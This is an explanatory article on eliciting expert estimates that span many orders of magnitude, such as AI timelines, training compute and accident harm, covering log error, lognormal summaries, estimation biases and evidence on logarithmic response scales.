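# Eliciting estimates that span orders of magnitude: AI timelines, compute and harm

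## What is different about estimating a quantity that could be off by a factor of a thousand?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on human judgement. Nobody can look up the year in which a machine will match a surgeon, or the cost of an accident that has not happened yet, so governments, companies and researchers ask people who know the subject. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning what a person believes into numbers. The numbers usually describe a subjective probability distribution, which is how likely the person thinks each possible value is. Morgan (2014) argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that such distributions can be a valuable addition to other evidence when governments make policy.

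Several AI questions have unusually wide uncertainty. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates three orders apart differ by a factor of a thousand. For some quantities in AI forecasting, it is not unusual for two informed people to disagree by that much. When uncertainty is this wide, some familiar habits lead to mistakes, such as measuring an error by subtraction or asking someone for a "best estimate".

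### Years, computation and harm

How many years will pass before someone can build an AI system that does a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon? How much computation will its training take? If it fails badly in use, how many people will die, or how many dollars will the failure cost?

Answers to the question about years span the smallest range. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers this question about surgeons and three other occupations, in an October 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. They also asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and when at every occupation. The pooled answers gave a 10% chance of the "every task" milestone by 2027, four years ahead, and a 50% chance of the "every occupation" milestone by 2116, 93 years ahead. Even between an early date for one milestone and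 a middling date for the other, the number of years differs by a factor of only about 23, a little under one and a half orders of magnitude.

Forecasts have moved since then, but even large changes in date have been small as ratios of the remaining wait. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its members had brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) The wait shrank from nearly four years to a little over two, roughly a quarter of an order of magnitude. Timeline estimates span roughly one to two orders of magnitude, apart from those of respondents who answer "never".

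Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that ten notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) of training computation by 2026.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra compared training such a system with 2020 algorithms to various readings of what it took to "train" the human brain. Counting only the computation in a single brain as it grows up gives a median of about 10^28 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary. Counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors back to the first neurons gives about 10^41,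 which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Cotra thought both readings unlikely, with weights of 5% and 10%, and put 65% on three hypotheses about scaled-up neural networks. Even the medians of those three range from about 10^31 to 10^38.

This spread reflects Cotra's own uncertainty, before anyone else disagrees with her. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recalls that there were intuitively appealing guesses but no obvious way to know the right number. Asking a narrower question helps less than one might hope. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, published a guess at how much more effective computation it takes to train a fully general AI than to train one that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. The best guess was four orders of magnitude, and anything from one to eight seemed plausible.

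For harm the span is harder to read off, because surveys tend to name a size of disaster and ask how likely it is. The sizes they name give an indirect guide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), one question concerns an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and another concerns a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. From 50 deaths to some 800 million is just over seven orders of magnitude. A study that the University of Queensland (2026) publicised in June has a threshold in between: there "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. (The two pairings value lives very differently, since $100 billion stands beside 50 deaths in one and beside a million in the other.)

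Estimates don't spread this widely just because they are in dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the yearly cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031, and experts give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, which is only about a third higher. Records from past years keep these estimates close together, but forecasters have no such records for the first serious accident with a new technology.

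### Counting errors as ratios

Suppose the true value is 1,000, and one person estimates 100 while another estimates 10,000. Each is off by a factor of ten, so it is natural to call them equally wrong, but their absolute errors are 900 and 9,000.

Measuring error by subtraction favors low guesses. If the true value is 1,000, an answer of 1 misses by 999 and an answer of 2,000 misses by 1,000, so the answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand scores slightly better than the one that is wrong by a factor of two. Percentage error has the same problem, because an answer that is too low can never be off by more than 100%. People scored either way on very uncertain quantities would learn to guess low.

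Log error removes the asymmetry. It is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the truth:

log error = log10(estimate / truth)

An exact answer scores 0, an answer ten times too high scores +1, and an answer ten times too low scores −1. If the true value is 1,000, answers of 100 and 10,000 have errors of the same size, while answers of 1 and 2,000 score −3 and about +0.3. The geometric mean, an average taken over logarithms, is based on the same reasoning, as are response scales marked 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Whether such scales improve people's answers is an empirical question.

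Log error is a reasonable measure of how much someone knew, but it plainly doesn't measure the harm their mistake would do. It treats confusing 10 deaths with 100 as equal to confusing 10 million with 100 million.

### Why "best estimate" is ambiguous

A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. For example, a person's 5% point is the value they think has a 5% chance of being above the truth. The median is the 50% point, so they think the truth is as likely to be above it as below.

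The lognormal distribution is the usual first choice for describing beliefs that span orders of magnitude. A quantity has this distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. On an ordinary scale, the distribution has a long right tail, and its mean lies above its median. It often arises when a quantity is the product of several uncertain factors, because the logarithms of the factors add, and sums of many independent uncertainties tend towards a bell curve. Cotra's neural-network estimate is a product of three uncertain factors: the computation the system does per second of experience, the number of seconds before feedback shows whether a change helped, and the number of such stretches that training needs. Cotra called the second factor her biggest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. Her combined estimate is a weighted mixture of different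 curves, so the lognormal is a simplification, but it is close enough to show the problem.

Take a respondent who is asked how many FLOP it will take to train the surgical system, and who gives a 5% point of 10^26 and a 95% point of 10^32. On the logarithmic scale the bell curve has its centre halfway between, at 29, so the median is 10^29. In a bell curve the 5% and 95% points lie 1.645 standard deviations from the centre. Here that distance is 3, which makes the standard deviation s = 3 / 1.645, or about 1.82 orders of magnitude. The mean of a lognormal distribution follows from these two numbers:

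mean = median × 10^(1.151 × s²)

The constant is half the natural logarithm of 10. With s = 1.82, the exponent is about 3.83, so the mean is a little over 6,700 times the median. That puts the mean at nearly 7 × 10^32 FLOP, above the respondent's own 95% point.

The mean really is this far above the median, because it weights every possible value by its probability and the values in the upper tail are enormous. The respondent left a 5% chance of more than 10^32 FLOP, which alone contributes at least 5 × 10^30 FLOP to the mean, or fifty times the median.

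The phrase "most likely value" is no safer. The curve per FLOP, drawn on an ordinary scale, peaks far below the median, at about 2 × 10^21. So one set of beliefs supports three answers to "What is your best estimate?":

| What "best estimate" might mean | Value in FLOP | Respondent's chance that the truth is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the curve on an ordinary scale | about 2 × 10^21 | over 99.99% |
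| Median | 10^29 | 50% |
| Mean | about 7 × 10^32 | about 2% |

The top and bottom rows differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude, though both summarize the same respondent's beliefs. Which row matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether a planned training run is more likely than not to suffice needs the median. Someone budgeting for expected deaths or losses needs the mean, and should worry that it depends on a tail nobody has observed. For deaths, the world's population at least caps the tail. Asking for a "best estimate" lets each respondent choose which row to report without saying which.

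The gap between the median and the mean shrinks quickly as the range narrows. If the same person gives 3 years and 100 years as her 5% and 95% points for the arrival of the system, the median is about 17 years and the mean about 31, which is still a real difference but less than a factor of two.

### Asking for values and asking for probabilities

Estimating a magnitude differs from estimating a probability because a magnitude has a unit and often no obvious upper limit, while a probability is a unitless number between 0 and 1. If the event in question happens, an estimated magnitude can be compared with the true value. A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability estimate was right, since someone who gave an event a 20% chance may have judged well even if it happens.

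Describing uncertainty about a magnitude involves both tasks, because every point on a person's probability curve pairs a value with a probability. The questioner fixes one and asks for the other.

In the quantile format, the questioner fixes the probability and the respondent supplies the value: "By what year will there be a 50% chance that an AI system can do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon?" In the probability format, the questioner fixes the value and the respondent supplies the probability: "What is the chance that an AI system will be able to do this by 2040?" Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to name the years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half to name the chances for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Other authors call these the fixed-probability and fixed-value formats.

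Both formats trace the same curve for someone with a complete and consistent set of beliefs, but a handful of questions in each format yields different information. The harm study from Queensland used a probability format with five levels of severity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts in the study judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm even with sensible precautions. From this we can learn about the chance of passing the catastrophic threshold, but not whether the experts had two million or two billion deaths in mind.

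A respondent is well calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 90% of her 90% ranges contain the true value. Overprecision means giving ranges that are too narrow to contain the true value as often as claimed. O'Hagan (2019) calls this overconfidence in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* and cites studies in which perhaps as few as 65% of the 95% ranges contained the true value.

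That figure is only a warning for AI questions. Some of the studies behind it used almanac facts such as the lengths of rivers, and O'Hagan notes that researchers may unconsciously pick facts with surprising answers. But overprecision causes unusually large errors for quantities with very wide plausible ranges. If the respondent in the example moves each end of her range outwards by one order of magnitude, to 10^25 and 10^33, her median stays the same but her mean rises about 950-fold.

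### What a good format should do

There is little direct evidence on which way of asking works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviews the available methods, adds new experiments, and reports a lack of empirical support for recommendations on almost every choice. O'Hagan explains that a proper test needs many real experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, answering questions whose answers later become known. For AI milestones, those answers could take decades to arrive. The health-care team therefore judged methods against principles set out beforehand. For magnitudes like the ones above, three requirements cover most of what matters.

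A format should let people express what they believe. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, some respondents thought a milestone would never arrive and typed "never" or "infinity" in a field meant for a number of years. The researchers recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years and report that their analysis was insensitive to the figure. A plain average would have been very sensitive to it, since one such answer among a thousand respondents adds 100,000 years to the average.

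The elicitation procedure should also avoid adding bias. In the one O'Hagan favours, each expert writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value, then a median, then the quartiles, which together with the median split the possible values into four equally likely parts. Nobody suggests a number to the expert, so the answers can't drift towards an outside figure.

Finally, it should yield answers that others can combine and check. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability for each milestone, fitted a curve to each person's three pairs, and averaged the curves. The pairs also revealed errors that a single best year from each person would not have. In 2023, 196 participants gave lower probabilities for later years. The chance that something will have happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, so the researchers removed those answers.

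## How do people misjudge very large quantities?

People tend to underestimate large quantities they don't know, such as the population of a distant city or the number of stars in the universe. Respondents bring this tendency to any question format. How much a better format can help depends on the cause of the error, which psychologists disagree about.

### Compression

In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 students 36 questions. Some tested general knowledge and others asked for the number of objects in a set, with correct answers ranging from moderately large to very large. For each question, the researchers plotted the median of the logged answers against the logarithm of the true value. Accurate medians would have followed a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.88 for 18 questions the team had used before and 0.91 for 18 new ones, the same as for an earlier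 set of 98 questions.

A slope below 1 is called compression, meaning that the estimates vary less, in ratio terms, than the true values. If one quantity is 1,000 times another and the slope is 0.9, typical estimates of the two differ by a factor of only about 500.

Jayles and colleagues simplified this to a line through the origin, which they used to pick out answers that might offset a group's underestimation:

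log10(typical estimate) = 0.9 × log10(true value)

When the true value is 1,000, the typical estimate is about 500. For 10^9, it is 10^8.1, or about 126 million, roughly an eighth of the truth. For 10^12, it is about 63 billion, a sixteenth of the truth. Each tenfold increase in the true value adds another −0.1 to the log error.

This formula can't be a general law for quantities that have units, because its predictions depend on the unit chosen. If the true requirement for training computation is 10^26 FLOP, the formula predicts a typical estimate of 10^23.4, which is 400 times too low. If the question instead counts in units of 10^18 FLOP, the true value is 10^8 units and the formula predicts 10^7.2, which is only about six times too low. Changing the unit doesn't change the slope of the line but moves the line off the origin, so the formula can't hold in both units. At best, it describes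 the kinds of question that the students answered.

The formula also doesn't show how much individuals differ. In *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020), 180 people estimated 32 quantities, and the slope was again below 1. The less people knew about a type of quantity, the more their answers spread out. The researchers point out that an estimate three orders of magnitude off would be absurd for a celebrity's age at death but plausible for the number of stars in the universe. The direction of the typical error was much less clearly related to how much people knew. The computation needed for a system that nobody has built is surely an unfamiliar quantity, so we should expect more disagreement about it, but we can't assume that the middle answer is too low by any particular amount.

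### Knowing the order and knowing the scale

Someone can know that Brazil has more people than Belgium without having much idea how many people live in either. Brown and Siegler (1993), in *Metrics and Mappings*, based a theory of estimation on this difference. Mapping knowledge is knowing where an item stands relative to others of its kind. Metric knowledge is knowing how the values are distributed, for instance that most countries have populations in the millions or tens of millions.

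People's sense of scale and their ability to rank quantities can change separately. In *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation* (Brown and Siegler, 1991), 24 students estimated the populations of 99 countries, studied the true figures for 24 of them, then estimated all 99 again. For the 75 countries they hadn't studied, the average student's median error fell from 20.9 million people to 10.9 million. But the rank correlation between estimates and truth, which is 1 when the order is perfect and 0 when there is no relation, rose only from 0.40 to 0.43. The students had learned the scale of national populations without learning much about which countries were larger. They also tended to give larger populations to countries they felt they knew well, both before and after studying the figures.

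Errors of an order of magnitude or more are mostly metric failures, meaning that the person has a wrong sense of scale. For example, the populations of Brazil, Egypt, Spain, Belgium and Croatia run from about 212 million down to 4 million. One person ranks them perfectly but believes each country has a tenth of its real population, so his log error is −1 on all five. Another knows the five figures but swaps Brazil with Egypt and Spain with Belgium, and her worst error is a factor of four. Even if she had the order exactly backwards, her average log error would be about the same size as his. Errors from a wrong ranking can't exceed the spread of the values being ranked, but errors from a wrong sense of scale can be any size.

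For the AI quantities that matter most, mapping knowledge doesn't take a forecaster far. She may be sure that a system able to do a surgeon's job will need more training computation than today's largest models, and still have no idea whether it will need two orders of magnitude more or ten. (If the quantity is also growing quickly, people's tendency to underrate exponential growth is a further problem.)

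### Placing numbers on a line

People's estimates of a country's population depend on both what they know about the country and how they handle numbers. To study only how people handle numbers, psychologists show someone a line with a number at each end and ask where a third number belongs. On a line from 0 to 1,000, linear placement puts 500 in the middle, and adults' placements are usually close to linear.

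People space numbers differently when the range is very wide. In one experiment, 60 people placed numbers on lines that started at 1 and ended at 10, 1,000 or 10^16. Their placements were close to linear on the shortest line and moved towards logarithmic spacing as the range widened, but didn't reach it. On the widest line, a hundred billion (10^11) would be almost on top of the 1 with linear spacing and 69% of the way along with logarithmic spacing. Eight participants who said they hadn't thought in number words such as "billion" placed it about halfway along on average. For the two larger numbers on the two wider lines, 77% of individual placements fell between the linear and logarithmic positions, so the pattern didn't come from some people using one scale and some the other.

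The mix of numbers also affected where people placed them. Another 76 people each placed 14 numbers on a line from 1 to 1,000, with all 14 in view. Those who got evenly spaced numbers placed them almost linearly. Others got numbers spaced by equal ratios, 11 of which were 138 or less, and they spread out the low numbers. They put 138 about 27% of the way along the line, roughly twice as far as it belongs on a linear scale. The effect was weaker among people who saw the numbers one at a time.

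Landy and colleagues found a different pattern with everyday number words. About half of their participants placed large numbers well. According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, about 35% used a "segmented" line. They put one million roughly halfway between one thousand and one billion, then spaced numbers evenly within each half. On a linear scale, one million belongs about 0.1% of the way along. Halfway is correct on a logarithmic scale, but these participants weren't using one, since their method puts 500 million about 75% of the way along and a logarithmic scale puts it at 95%. They seem to treat "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced steps. Questions about damage in dollars use these same words, so a respondent may misjudge how far apart a $500 million loss and a $5 billion loss are. FLOP counts are too large to have everyday names, so questions about compute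 avoid this problem, though they probably introduce others.

People who are better at placing numbers on a line are also slightly better at estimating real quantities. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) had German speakers estimate the populations of 32 countries and then place 22 numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000. Among the 286 participants analysed, the typical population estimate was off by 0.36 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.3. Participants who were one standard deviation better at the line task were 0.09 standard deviations more accurate about populations.

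In a second experiment with 592 people, that figure fell to 0.04. Kreis and colleagues also asked these participants how often they had engaged with the topic of country populations. Engagement predicted accuracy more strongly (0.17), but skill on the line still made a small contribution after the researchers controlled for engagement. Half the participants used a line running to 100 million, which matched the populations better, but this didn't strengthen the link. A single self-rating is a crude measure of knowledge, so it is a little less certain that the contribution is independent of what people know. Either way, the effect is so small that testing AI forecasters on number lines would tell us very little about whose estimates to trust.

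### Where compression comes from

One explanation is that the mind represents number logarithmically, so that 10 and 100 feel as far apart as 100 and 1,000. Kim and Opfer defend a version of this explanation in *Development of Numerosity Estimation*. They flashed between 5 and 29 dots on a screen for two seconds and asked people to mark the number on a line from 0 to 30. They scored the placements from 0 (perfectly linear) to 1 (perfectly logarithmic). Children of five and six scored 1 on almost every trial. Adults scored 0.60 on their first trial in one experiment and 0.70 in another, but by the last trial their scores had fallen to 0 and 0.18, respectively.

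Kim and Opfer were responding to Cicchini and colleagues, who had proposed that answers curve because each one drifts towards the numbers from earlier trials. But adults' placements curved most on the first trial, when there were no earlier numbers. This is good evidence that Cicchini's explanation is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the mind represents numbers logarithmically. Each of the 20 adults in the first experiment began with a different number of dots, so the first-trial curve rests on one answer per number. Curved answers that straighten with practice might also come simply from people being new to a task.

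In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) gave adults unfamiliar number formats and got logarithmic-looking placements on a number line, over ranges that adults normally handle linearly. If notation alone can change the pattern of placements, that pattern is a poor guide to how the mind stores numbers. *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, which tested schoolchildren and adults, suggests a middle position in which one person has several ways of representing number and the context affects which one they use. This seems to me to fit the evidence from wide ranges best as well, since the spacing of a single logarithmic mental scale shouldn't change with the mix of numbers people are shown.

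Storing quantities as logarithms would not by itself make people's estimates too low, because someone who converts the logarithm back correctly will get the right answer. A slope of 0.9 also requires an error in the conversion or in what the person believed to begin with.

Regression to the middle produces such a slope without any fault in the conversion. Suppose a person has a rough sense of a quantity's size and also knows what size such quantities usually are. If both uncertainties follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, her most accurate guess lies between the two:

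log estimate = usual + w × (rough sense − usual), where w = S² / (S² + E²)

Here S is the standard deviation of the true logarithms across the questions, and E is the standard deviation of the error in her rough sense. If S is three orders of magnitude and E is one, then w is 9/10, and her typical estimates rise with the true values at a slope of 0.9 on a log scale. She compresses her estimates because doing so makes them more accurate. This explanation also implies that she will overestimate quantities below the usual size. If she underestimates everything on a list of large quantities, her idea of the usual size must come from smaller numbers, perhaps those of everyday life.

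Wrong beliefs about particular items also matter. In *Modeling Judgment Errors in Naturalistic Numerical Estimation*, Zou and Bhatia (2019) asked 50 people for the calories in 200 foods and another 51 for infant mortality in 200 countries. They then built two kinds of model to predict the average answers. For the first, they assumed that people knew the truth but distorted it in reporting, and fitted a curve from true values to answers. For the second, they used only the words associated with each food or country, without the true values. Predictions from the best distortion curve correlated 0.61 with the average answers about calories and 0.78 with those about mortality, while predictions from word associations correlated 0.83 with both. Word associations had a smaller advantage in predicting individuals' answers, and only a slight one for mortality (0.47 against 0.43).

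The participants also overestimated infant mortality in nearly every country, so people don't always guess low. Both quantities in Zou and Bhatia's experiments vary over a far smaller range than the computation estimates, but the result still shows the difference between misreporting a belief and holding a wrong one. A new response scale can help someone report a belief, but it won't correct the belief itself.

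### What this implies for a logarithmic answer scale

If people naturally think of magnitudes in ratios, a scale marked 1, 10, 100, 1,000 should suit them, because they don't have to convert a sense of ratio into a position on a linear scale. The benefit should be largest on the first few questions, where Kim and Opfer found the most curvature, and should appear even when nobody has taught respondents how the scale works.

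If the response task causes the errors, they depend largely on what the respondent is used to. An engineer who reads exponents every day might answer accurately on a logarithmic scale that distorts the answers of someone who has never seen one, and practice with the scale should reduce the distortion.

The experiments with different ranges and mixes of numbers suggest that people may spread their answers over whatever scale they get. If so, the choice of end points could matter as much as the spacing. A test that swaps a linear scale from 0 to 1,000 for a logarithmic one from 1 to 10^12 changes both the end points and the spacing, so it couldn't show which of them affected the answers. To separate the two, a researcher would have to keep the logarithmic spacing and change only the end points.

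Switching to a logarithmic scale would not remove regression to the middle, since it comes from not knowing enough. But the switch might change the value that people's estimates drift towards. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10^12 is about 500 billion if the scale is linear and one million if it is logarithmic. A respondent who knows nothing and clicks near the centre would therefore give answers more than five orders of magnitude apart on the two scales.

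### Experts and lay people

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers. None of the experiments compared experts with lay people on the same quantities, so the evidence about experts is indirect. People who had engaged more with country populations estimated them slightly better, and groups with more prior information disagreed less. Both findings suggest that expertise helps when relevant knowledge exists.

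AI researchers have advantages over the public on some questions because they have seen figures for existing training runs, which gives them metric knowledge, and are used to reading FLOP counts in powers of ten. But these advantages don't extend to questions about a system or an accident unlike any on record, as the wide spread of Cotra's own estimates shows. An expert on AI risk may be excellent at ranking accidents by severity but have no better basis than anyone else for estimating the number of deaths.

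Raising an expert panel's compute estimates to correct for a slope of 0.9 would be a mistake. That figure comes from students answering questions with known answers, and nobody has shown that AI experts err by the same amount or even in the same direction.

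## Does a logarithmic response scale reduce bias?

A logarithmic response scale probably helps some people with their central estimates, but there seems to be no published experiment that tests this properly. A proper test would put the same questions about magnitudes to two randomly assigned groups, one answering on a linear scale and the other on a logarithmic scale, and compare both sets of answers with the truth. The closest evidence comes from forecasts made during an epidemic, experiments on other answer formats, and studies in the 1970s of how people judge odds.

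### What the scale changes

Imagine a slider 1,000 pixels wide for the number of people an accident might kill, running from 0 to a million. If the slider is linear, each pixel is worth 1,000 deaths, so a respondent who expects 50 deaths has no way to enter her answer. If it is logarithmic and runs from 1 to a million, each factor of ten gets a sixth of the width. Fifty deaths is then 28% of the way along, and moving the handle by one pixel changes the answer by about 1.4% wherever it starts. She loses some precision at the top, where a pixel near 900,000 is worth about 12,500 deaths instead of 1,000. That hardly matters when nobody knows the answer to within a factor of ten. (A logarithmic scale has no zero, so "no deaths" needs a separate button.)

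The scale also changes what a symmetric range means. If a respondent estimates 1,000 and extends her range equally far in both directions on a logarithmic scale, she multiplies and divides by the same factor, so a range that reaches 10,000 starts at 100. On a linear scale, she adds and subtracts the same amount, so the range would have to start at minus 8,000. If she thinks in ratios, she can make her range lopsided on a linear scale, but she has to work out by how much.

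A linear scale is impractical for some AI quantities. If it extends to 10^32 FLOP, everything below 10^30 falls in the first 1% of its length, and Cotra's medians for training computation spanned far more than those two orders of magnitude. For these quantities, the realistic alternative to a logarithmic slider is a box where people type a number or an exponent. For AI timelines, a scale from 1 to 100 years is usable with either linear or logarithmic spacing.

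### Why a curve drawn on a log axis can mislead

In some elicitation tools, the respondent shapes a whole probability curve by moving handles, and the tool redraws the curve as she goes. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the curve's appearance can mislead her about her own forecast.

Suppose she is forecasting how many cases of a disease a country will report, and her curve on a log axis is flat from 100 to 10,000. The ranges 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 are equally long on that axis, so she has given them the same probability, say 30% each. But the lower range contains about 900 possible counts and the upper one about 9,000, so on average a count in the lower range is ten times as likely as a count in the upper one. On an ordinary axis, the same forecast would be tall and narrow on the left, with a long, low tail on the right.

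The general rule for moving a curve from one axis to the other is:

f(x) = g(log10 x) / (x ln 10)

Here g is the height of the curve on the log axis, in probability per order of magnitude, and f is its height on the ordinary axis, in probability per case. The rule holds because a given range of counts must have the same probability on both axes. A small step dx along the ordinary axis covers dx / (x ln 10) orders of magnitude, where ln 10, the natural logarithm of 10, is about 2.303, so g must be divided by x ln 10 to give f. Dividing by x raises the curve at low values and lowers it at high ones.

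Quantiles survive this change of axis. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of fewer than 1,000 cases, she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the logarithm of the count is below 3. The peak of the curve does not survive. If the curve on the log axis is a bell curve with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, then:

peak on the ordinary axis = median × 10^(−2.303 × s²)

A lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 cases and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude peaks at about 266 cases on a linear axis, roughly a quarter of the median. The curve is nearly twice as high at the peak as at 1,000. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the peak is at about 1/200 of the median.

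Someone who thinks "1,000 is the most likely number" will naturally centre the hump at 1,000. That matches her belief if she means that 1,000 is her median. But if she means that 1,000 is the single most likely count, she should have centred a hump of that width at about 3,800, and she couldn't tell this from the picture.

The tails also mislead, because they look like mirror images. In this example, the lower 5% of her probability covers counts below about 150, while the upper 5% starts at about 6,600 and has no obvious upper limit. A tool can prevent much of the confusion by printing the 5% point, the median and the 95% point next to the curve, since those values are the same on either axis.

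### Mpox forecasts on Metaculus

The closest evidence from real forecasts comes from the 2022 outbreak of mpox (formerly monkeypox). *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, between May 19 and July 31 of that year. The researchers had emailed infectious disease modellers to ask for forecasts, but only one reported submitting any, so this is mostly evidence about keen amateurs.

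Three of the six questions used a logarithmic scale and asked for the total number of cases by July 1 in Europe, the United States and Canada. Two used a linear scale and asked how many countries would confirm a case by July 31 and how many US states would report one by July 1. The remaining question was a yes-or-no question about whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency.

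People forecasted a count by adjusting a logistic curve, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. They dragged handles to move, widen or narrow it, and could combine up to five such curves.

McAndrew and colleagues pooled the curves and scored the result with a measure that penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the truth. They compared each score with that of a random walk, a simple model whose central forecast is the latest count. Forecasts on the logarithmic scale scored better than those on the linear scale, mostly at two and three weeks ahead.

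The evidence for this difference is weak, though. In a regression, the logarithmic scale was associated with a score 0.21 lower (lower is better), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 lower to 0.08 higher (p = 0.15). The data cover only five counts from a single outbreak, each forecast at several dates. The benchmark, a model that assumes no growth, may also have made forecasts on the logarithmic questions look better. It does badly when a quantity is growing fast, and cases can keep multiplying after most states have reported their first.

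The shape of the forecasts is more informative than the scores. The researchers picked one person's five-week-ahead forecast of Canadian cases at random, and it looked like a reasonable hump on the log axis but had a long right tail on the linear axis. Forecasts made on the logarithmic scale were generally skewed like this, more so at longer horizons, while those made on the linear scale had almost no skew.

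Forecasts should also narrow as the date approaches, because less can change in the time left. The linear-scale forecasts narrowed, though not always around the truth, while the logarithmic ones did not. One week before the question on Canada closed, the country already had 260 cases, yet the 10th percentile of the pooled forecast was 38. A running total can't fall, so at least a tenth of the pooled probability was on impossible values.

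McAndrew and colleagues suspect that many forecasters never intended such wide ranges, and that the ranges improved their scores by luck. Most people's medians were too low, but the long right tails put some probability near the actual outcome, which the researchers say "saved" the forecasts. If the outbreak had died out, the same tails would have made the scores worse.

This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Some of the skew may have been deliberate, since an epidemic that is still doubling can exceed a forecast by far more cases than it can fall short. Old forecasts may also have kept the pooled ranges wide. The researchers gave every forecaster's curve equal weight, however old it was, and people typically made their last revision about a week after their first forecast. The exception was the question about the number of countries, which used a linear scale and which people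 kept revising for weeks. Metaculus also didn't let anyone assign zero probability to a range, so some probability fell on impossible values whichever scale a question used.

The logistic curve adds to the problem. Once its 90% range on a log axis stretches from a nineteenth of the median to 19 times the median, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude each way, the curve has no hump on the ordinary axis and falls from left to right. McAndrew and colleagues noticed that forecasts on the logarithmic scale "tended to look exponential" as the date approached, which is consistent with this. The respondent in the earlier compute example had a range of three orders of magnitude each way, so a forecaster like her who used this tool would see a hump on the log axis that disappears on the ordinary axis.

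The logarithmic scale didn't eliminate underestimation either. Individual medians were too low on average for all five counts, whichever scale the question used, except that forecasts for Canada were too high in the last two days. Forecasters also stayed close to the latest figures. One to three weeks ahead, the rank correlation between the latest count and the peak of a person's curve was between 0.72 and 0.76 for the three case counts, 0.53 for US states and 0.41 for countries. Following the latest count is partly good practice, so these correlations don't show that the logarithmic scale made people rely too heavily on recent data. They also give no sign that it reduced such reliance.

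Metaculus staff chose the scale for each question, using logarithmic scales for case totals and linear scales for counts of countries and states, which have a natural ceiling. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the quantity being forecast. McAndrew and colleagues say they can't tell whether forecasters misunderstood the scale, and they call for a randomised study to test the same questions on both scales.

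### Typing, sliding and drawing

The three experiments below compared answer formats under controlled conditions. None included a logarithmic scale, so they can't settle whether one reduces bias, but they show what an answer format can change.

Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, had 1,805 people in Japan either type a number or mark a position on one of six linear scales. The scales differed in their labels and in whether a marker initially appeared at zero. In one experiment, people saw a picture of 183 to 986 dots for five seconds and estimated the number of dots, between 0 and 1,000. In another, they answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mont Blanc, also within a stated range.

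People who typed their answers gave round numbers on more than half of the questions, while people who used a scale did so on about one question on average. But neither format was clearly more accurate. For example, the average typed answer did not differ significantly from the true number on four of the nine dot pictures, compared with two to five for the average scale answer, depending on the scale. Shape of Code's *Answering via a scale to improve estimation accuracy* (2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the dot data, found that the average error was at most 10% higher for typed answers than for scale answers.

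Rounding had a larger effect on small groups. When Honda and colleagues simulated groups of different sizes by drawing answers at random, typed answers generally had to be averaged over more people to approach their best accuracy. This could matter for panels of AI experts, which are often small. But on a question about compute, rounding to the nearest power of ten changes an answer by a factor of about three at most, which is minor when experts disagree by several orders of magnitude.

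*Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* (Simas, 2024), a survey experiment for the polling company YouGov, found a clearer difference. Simas randomly assigned Americans to answer 15 questions on a scale from 0 to 100 with either sliders or text boxes. Slider answers were significantly higher on all but one question. On nine questions, people estimated the share of a political group that supported a policy, and Simas compared their answers with a large election survey. Text box answers were significantly less accurate than slider answers on six of the nine.

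Her explanation is that people typing a number think mainly about the bottom of the range, while people using a slider think about both ends and so give higher answers. If so, the sliders may have been more accurate only because the typed answers were too low. On questions where people tend to guess too high, the same upward shift would make answers less accurate. As with the mpox tails, an improved score doesn't show that people expressed their beliefs better.

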